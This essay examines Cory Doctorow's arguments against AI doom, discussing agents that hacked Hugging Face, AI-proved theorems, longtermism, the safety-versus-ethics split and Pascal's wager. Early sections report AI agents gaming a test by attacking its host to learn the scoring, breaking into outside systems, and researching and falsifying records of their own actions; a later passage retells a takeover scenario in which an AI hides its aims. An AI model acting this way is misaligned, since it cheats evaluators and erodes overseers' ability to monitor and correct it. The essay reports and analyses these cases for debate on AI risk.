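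He is right about the style. Dramatic language in the messages is not evidence that the agents felt excitement or malice, and journalists did not explain anything by bringing up Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Doctorow (2015) argued in *Skynet Ascendant* that popular science fiction reveals the fears of its own time and is terrible at predicting the future. Those fears may explain why the story spread so widely, but the intrusion still happened.

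Doctorow is broadly right about the loop too, but the loop is how an agent pursues a goal. The program repeatedly gives the model the task and the results of its last action, so the model can try something else. A chess program also consists of simple steps, so the simplicity of an agent's parts doesn't show that the agent is harmless.

Doctorow's description of the chatbot as a "front-end to a database" of old contests is harder to defend. Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, reports that the agents found and used a previously unknown security flaw. Records of old contests could not have contained that flaw, although they could have taught a model how to look for it.

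METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident and published its findings in August, and the journalist Mathew Ingram quotes them. The agents had shared information, and some put their own tasks at risk by taking part in experiments to learn something useful to the others. Together they got further than any could have alone. METR thought they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. The agents also researched ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions, and in trials they falsified some.

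This is closer to what doomers warn about than anything a Roomba does, because people supervise agents partly by reading those records. Doctorow could reply that the agents learned all of it from human examples. They may have, but that wouldn't make them any safer than agents that worked out for themselves how to cheat and cover their tracks.

The first report of the attack came from the victim, not from OpenAI, which might gain from a reputation for powerful agents. Marcus, who has no interest in flattering language models, concluded that people "aren't wrong to be concerned".

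Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems. In a September 2026 assessment, the company judged their behaviour reckless and misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developers wanted, but found no attempt to conceal it. An outside investigator's verdict would be more credible than a company's judgment of its own product. If the finding is right, these models were more like the Roomba than the AI in many stories of extinction, which forms its own plan and hides it. However, reckless systems do more harm as they become more capable.

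### The mathematics results

Doctorow treats the mathematical results of 2026 as advertising. In *Separable* he calls them part of a series of "extremely flash demos" that AI companies spend capital on to attract more. He points out that most people can't judge advanced mathematics, and that mathematicians constantly receive supposed breakthroughs from amateurs. None of the experts he knows has ever found a real one.

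*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) lists the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, along with other problems of similar stature, among those that AI has recently helped to solve. It is a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

That check makes the phonograph a poor comparison. Edison's trick depended on what listeners could hear, and listeners get better with practice. A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before, so the outcome doesn't depend on how eloquent or familiar the proof is. It can also tell a real proof from an amateur's mistake without using an expert's time. The theorem is true even though OpenAI may well have spent a fortune on it to impress investors.

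Sceptics had expected less of AI models. On 28 August Schneier and Rafi (2026), in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, wrote that the models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though they granted that the models were producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers. That month Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems, apparently including some of the Millennium problems, without success "(yet)" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). By 4 December Braverman was discussing proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

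Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work. Brown also said in August that OpenAI's model was not creating new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures, and a proof of an old conjecture doesn't refute that.

Some mathematicians share his sense that a proof without a mathematician lacks something. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who saw the product of mathematics as "clarity and understanding". Thurston thought theorems alone were not enough, so by his standard a proof that nobody understands leaves the work unfinished.

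Borretti (2026), in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, used Doctorow's phrase three months before Doctorow did and drew a darker conclusion from it. Borretti expects AI systems to use the new mathematics in science, and the new science in engineering, without any human needing to understand either. Borretti predicts that companies that insist on understanding will lose to those that don't, leaving people surrounded by devices that nobody can explain. This would be a serious loss of control even if no machine were conscious or hostile, but it is only a forecast. Braverman objects to the habit of asking what will happen to mathematics, because mathematicians who ask this become spectators when they could be deciding what they want to happen.

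### From capability to extinction

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. The goal is exact, a program can check every attempt, and nobody is trying to stop the system from succeeding. Hacking also gives quick feedback, since an attack either gets in or fails, but defenders try to stop it. Hugging Face's security staff used their own AI agents to detect the intrusion. A system that set out to disempower humanity would face far more opponents for far longer, and it would have few chances to practise.

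Much else would have to happen before the worse ending of "AI 2027", a well-known forecast that Alexander helped to write, could come true. Pinker (2026) retells this ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* A superintelligence hides its aims until people believe it is safe, brings prosperity and cures for most diseases, covers the land with factories, and then kills almost everyone in 2030. Pinker, a psychologist, has been sceptical of such stories since at least 2018. The incidents of 2026 included a few elements of this scenario, such as cheating, indifference to damage and an interest in altering records. None involved a system that held a hostile aim of its own over months or years, or one that could keep running without the people who operate its computers.

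The doomers' estimates are consistent with these doubts. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Hubinger has put it at 10%. Both therefore think that humanity will probably survive, so a critic who calls their estimates hype has to show that the chance of extinction is far smaller than they say, not just that extinction is unlikely.

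Doctorow's horse analogy would show that language models can't become dangerous in the way the warnings say if the models had a known ceiling, but the results of 2026 make a low ceiling harder to believe in than it was in 2020. Those results don't confirm the doomers' figures either, because a theorem and a break-in don't show how often a much more capable system would end in catastrophe. People who agree about this evidence can still disagree about how much weight to give a small or uncertain chance of extinction against harms that are already happening. Doctorow compares giving that chance great weight to Pascal's wager.

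## Effective altruism, longtermism and the split between AI safety and AI ethics

Doctorow also thinks people who fear extinction by AI have the wrong priorities. He says the debate between the effective altruism and effective accelerationism movements draws attention away from people companies already harm with automated systems.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort does the most good. Crary (2023) writes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it just over a decade earlier, and that it first concentrated on global poverty and animals in factory farms. Groups linked to it came to direct more than $400 million a year. Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Some longtermists go further and hold that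 effects on the far future should usually decide what people do now. Extinction matters especially to them because it would kill the present generation and prevent all later ones.

Effective accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with few restrictions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for this view in October 2023. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, writes in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that Andreessen considers people who slow AI down no better than murderers, because AI might save lives.

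AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing severe harm, including loss of human control. AI ethics is work on present harms such as bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. Neither name fits well. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that a biased system used by the police is a safety problem for the people it affects, and that longtermism is itself a position in ethics.

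### "The real AI fight"

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Many people explained the dispute as one between effective altruists who wanted caution and an accelerationist chief executive. In "The real AI fight", published on 27 November, Doctorow replied that the two sides are nearly indistinguishable, because both believe that adding data and computing power can turn a language model into a superintelligence, and they disagree about how fast to do it.

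He credits the point to White, who argued that both movements assume an immensely powerful AI is imminent. In White's view, this assumption leaves little room to discuss the hidden workers behind AI products, biased algorithms or the rights of artists, which is "incredibly convenient" for anyone who hopes to profit from AI. Doctorow regards AI ethicists, who do discuss these issues, as the real opposition. He writes that on a graph of every position on AI, doomers and accelerationists would be at the same spot and the ethicists about a million miles away.

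He also cites Emily Bender, a computational linguist who collects cases of criti-hype, such as reporters repeating Altman's unsupported claims. She describes the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists as billionaires spending money to bring about the science fiction they grew up on, helped by philosophers who put the same silly ideas into fancy words.

Doctorow's example of a present harm is Cigna, an American health insurer that uses a claims-evaluation engine to deny claims. His example of a good use is the work of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a small nonprofit he donates to. The group uses a language model to extract each police officer's name and role in the case from the Innocence Project New Orleans' files on wrongful convictions, which helps to free innocent people. He says such projects treat people with respect, while OpenAI and its competitors treat them as instruments,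 for profit now and for a superintelligence later.

The examples support Doctorow's view that an owner's purpose can matter more than how advanced a system is, since an insurer could refuse claims with quite simple software. But in both examples the system does roughly what its owner wants, while safety researchers worry most about systems that do what nobody wants.

Doctorow calls himself a materialist, meaning he thinks physical processes, not a soul, make him who he is. He says this is why he cares less about hypothetical software than about "the material lives of people today". That doesn't follow, because a machine that killed people in five years would end the material lives of people who are alive today.

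### Who belongs with whom

White distinguished between the groups more carefully than Doctorow. White wrote that there are "far more than two sides" and added in a footnote that the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. Doctorow leaves out both qualifications and treats effective altruists, doomers and safety researchers as one "crowd" with software to sell. He says they market it by claiming it is about to become self-aware.

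Doctorow's argument may describe some executives, but Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, and academics such as Häggström have no model to sell. The groups do overlap. Häggström says many safety researchers have a background in effective altruism, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction while racing to develop AI.

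Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, answers a similar argument by the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, who group effective altruism, longtermism and five related movements under one acronym. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders find strange, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech. This explains why doomers and accelerationists look alike to Doctorow. But Republicans and Democrats still pass different laws, and a government of doomers would halt the most advanced AI projects, while accelerationists would remove the limits on them.

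Häggström points out that people have paired the camps in every possible way. In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, whom he counts as an accelerationist, and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark over whether AI could threaten human existence. Torres, like Doctorow, groups safety with acceleration against ethics. Häggström used to find that absurd but now sees some support for it in the behaviour of the AI companies' leaders. He would still prefer safety and ethics to unite against the accelerationists, because both want developers to be careful. Doctorow's grouping is useful for describing what people believe about superintelligence, but Häggström's better describes what they want governments to do.

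### Whether the fear depends on longtermism

Doctorow's harshest attack on effective altruists is in *Machina economicus*, published on Pluralistic in April 2025. He says they feel entitled to ignore or even worsen the misery of billions of real people if they are helping "an octodecillion artificial people 10,000 years from now". An octodecillion is a one followed by 57 zeros.

Doctorow ridicules the conclusion without saying which step towards it is wrong. Most people accept some version of its moral premise, that future people matter. Brennan gives the example of climate policy, under which drivers pay more for petrol now so that an island is not underwater in a century.

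Müller and Spielkamp's 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, makes the argument that Doctorow leaves out. They wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously and agree that future individuals matter, but they object to how longtermists weigh them. Longtermists multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, so even a 1% chance outweighs any harm to people alive now. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probability is a personal judgment, because nobody can observe repeated trials of a new technology as they can with coin tosses. They add that this calculation leaves out rights and dignity, and that it may favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe,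 yet longtermists give that possibility far less attention.

These are serious objections to longtermism, but they don't answer people who expect a catastrophe soon. Häggström used to defend AI safety with longtermist arguments and still thinks them valid, but he now finds them needlessly roundabout in public debate, when he could say that his readers and their families might die within years. If AI had a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 800 million, without counting anyone not yet born. Doctorow would reject the 10%, but his disagreement with the doomers would then be about AI rather than the value of future generations.

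Brennan's conclusion that philosophy plays no real part in the dispute is too strong. Bristow and colleagues agree that the dispute stems partly from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but they also find a difference in values. Safety researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, while ethicists give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. So two people who both put the risk at 1% could still divide a research budget very differently.

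### Whether talk of doom distracts from present harms

Doom talk might distract from present harms by making the public care less about them, or by diverting money and legislators' time. The best evidence is about the effect on public concern.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes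 or, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still considered more likely than extinction. One result fit the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

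*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines is very different from following years of news coverage. The experiments also didn't measure foundation funding or legislators' time, which are limited even if people rate every danger as serious.

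Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but AI ethics might not have received that money otherwise. Open Philanthropy has roots in effective altruism and also funds charities that help people alive today. Without the fear of AI, it might have spent more on malaria or farm animals. In that case, the "distraction" would have taken money from the movement's original causes.

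Häggström adds that the amount of attention given to AI's dangers need not be fixed. Warnings of extinction might interest more people in all of AI's effects on society, so that AI ethics gets more attention even if AI safety gains more. He cites a study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics received substantially more attention and resources during the rest of 2023, after two widely publicised open letters about AI risk that spring. The letters may not have caused the increase, since GPT-4 came out at about the same time and would have raised interest in AI anyway.

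Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine forums on AI. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) say that one of the nine dealt entirely with doom. Müller and Spielkamp point to a less visible influence on legislators, through an Open Philanthropy fellowship that had placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who led the forums.

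Bender and Hanna were mainly complaining about Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime champion of labour, who had just hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI". Hanna said he mentioned data centres and workers in asides but devoted most of the event to doom. This is the sort of case Doctorow has in mind. But their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, had attended a press conference Sanders gave with union leaders a few weeks earlier. She thought he was "really on point" about AI and labour, apart from a few remarks about doom. The panel took time Sanders could have spent on workers, but he evidently hadn't dropped the subject.

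Talking about present harms may also be a better tactic. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that people grow more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This could help anyone campaigning to restrain AI companies, whatever their reason. However, if warnings of extinction have so little effect on the public, they probably don't distract people much from present harms either.

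### Pascal's wager

In April 2026 Doctorow debated AI in Montreal with Bengio and the writer and film-maker Astra Taylor. The Canadian broadcaster CBC aired the discussion as *Will AI save us or damn us?* (2026). Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the techniques behind today's AI and now leads LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safe AI systems. According to Doctorow, Bengio insisted several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions.

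Doctorow gave his answer the following week in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*. Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should try to believe in God, because a believer risks only a few pleasures for the chance to gain eternity in heaven and avoid eternity in hell. Doctorow thinks Bengio reasons the same way about AI, and he asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says humanity has already spent more than $1.4 trillion on the search for a machine god, and that Altman wants another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Elon Musk has talked of taking the planets apart to build a shell around the sun and capture all its energy, and Doctorow writes that if even that failed, a believer could ask for a second sun.

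That is a good question to ask people who want to build a superintelligence, but Bengio is warning about one. Companies spent those trillions on making AI more powerful, and many doomers would be delighted if they stopped. A doomer asks people to stake the cost of precautions, such as tests, audits and slower development.

Doctorow could instead ask doomers what would persuade them that the danger is small. Survival alone wouldn't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but the reasons behind the forecast are easier to check. If models stopped improving for years despite heavy spending, or developers found a reliable way to verify what a system would do, doomers should lower their estimates.

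The comparison with Pascal has a mathematical problem too. Pascal's reward is infinite, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so his argument is the same whether the chance that God exists is one in ten or one in a billion. When the possible loss is finite, the probability matters. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people means eight expected deaths, compared with 800 million at 10%.

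People who put the risk at 10% therefore reject the comparison. They don't need an infinite loss to justify precautions, just as a passenger doesn't need one to avoid a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people. Price notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

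Bengio had rejected the comparison two years before the debate, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). In an earlier post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he suggested averaging the probabilities that a range of experts give, which makes sense only if the size of the probability matters.

Some arguments about AI do resemble Pascal's wager. In Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Brennan concedes that "some very silly people" have reasoned from a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping septillions of future beings. People can't think sensibly about chances that small. Pascal's critics also ask which of many rival gods to worship, and these arguments have the same problem. An accelerationist can claim that any delay might deprive septillions of future beings of a good life, so the same kind of calculation can be used to argue for haste as easily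 as for caution.

Doctorow would do better to object that the 10% is a guess. Müller and Spielkamp are right that no repeated trials support such a number. But an unknown probability could be high as well as low, and Price points out that the Challenger engineers had no large set of trials to rely on either. Doctorow needs a reason to think the true figure is very small, and the comparison with Pascal doesn't give him one.

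### Corporations as artificial life forms

Later in the same post, Doctorow looks for common ground with Bengio. He says he too is terrified of artificial life forms that people created and can no longer control, but he means limited liability corporations, which already exist. He accuses them of corrupting public knowledge and taking over legislatures, agencies and courts.

He had worked out the idea a year earlier in *Machina economicus*, where he borrowed the novelist Charlie Stross's description of a corporation as a "slow AI". Doctorow thinks corporations behave like the perfectly rational and selfish person economists sometimes imagine, who would push a stranger in front of a bulldozer to gain a cent. Hardly any real people behave like that. An executive who cares only about shareholders would let a worker die if the fine were $1,000,000 and the saving $1,000,000.01. Doctorow also cites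 the writer Ted Chiang, who suggests that executives who say they fear AI are really afraid of the companies they nominally run.

US courts have extended constitutional protections to corporations since the late nineteenth century. In *Rights for robots*, published on Pluralistic the day before the post on Pascal, Doctorow argues that this has let the rich manufacture "people" who intervene in politics on their behalf, and he warns against granting personhood to chatbots as well.

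The comparison supports the doomers' argument more than Doctorow admits, since he believes that a corporation can escape control without a mind of its own. But corporations act through employees, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, as Coxon did. AI systems may lack that restraint. A corporation that replaced its employees with AI agents would lose much of it, so Doctorow's fear and Bengio's could both come true together.

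Bengio wants AI to be an international "digital public good" that outsiders can inspect. Doctorow wants the same for ordinary software, because he fears that President Trump could order American companies to switch off another country's tractors, or Denmark's phones and office programs. He ends by proposing that they start by building open replacements for American technology, as a prototype for Bengio's project. Defeating the corporations might leave nobody with the means to build a superintelligence. If that danger remained, Doctorow promises to help recruit the programmers who had defeated the corporations to fight it.

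This order of work suits Doctorow better than Bengio. Replacing so much software and breaking the power of the largest companies would take many years, and someone who expects superhuman AI soon can't wait that long. Open software for phones and tractors also wouldn't make an AI system safe.

Other measures would help both the safety and ethics camps straight away. Auditors with a legal right to inspect AI companies could look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps already support many of the same policies. Häggström quotes Alexander's 2022 appeal to both camps, made shortly after users had learned to get racist remarks and drug recipes out of ChatGPT. Alexander told them to stop quarrelling because "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs".
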